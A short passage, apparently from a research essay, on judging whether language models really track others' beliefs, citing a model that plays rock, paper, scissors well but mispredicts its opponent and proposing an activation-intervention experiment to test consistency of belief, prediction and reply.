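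A model can also meet a later criterion and fail an earlier one. DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B, for example, played rock, paper, scissors almost perfectly but often mispredicted its opponent. Answers alone will never be enough for people who care about the computation behind them. They could ask for an experiment in which researchers change only the part of the model's activations that records whether Ben heard the news. The model's statement of Ben's belief, its prediction of his choice and its reply to him should then all change together.
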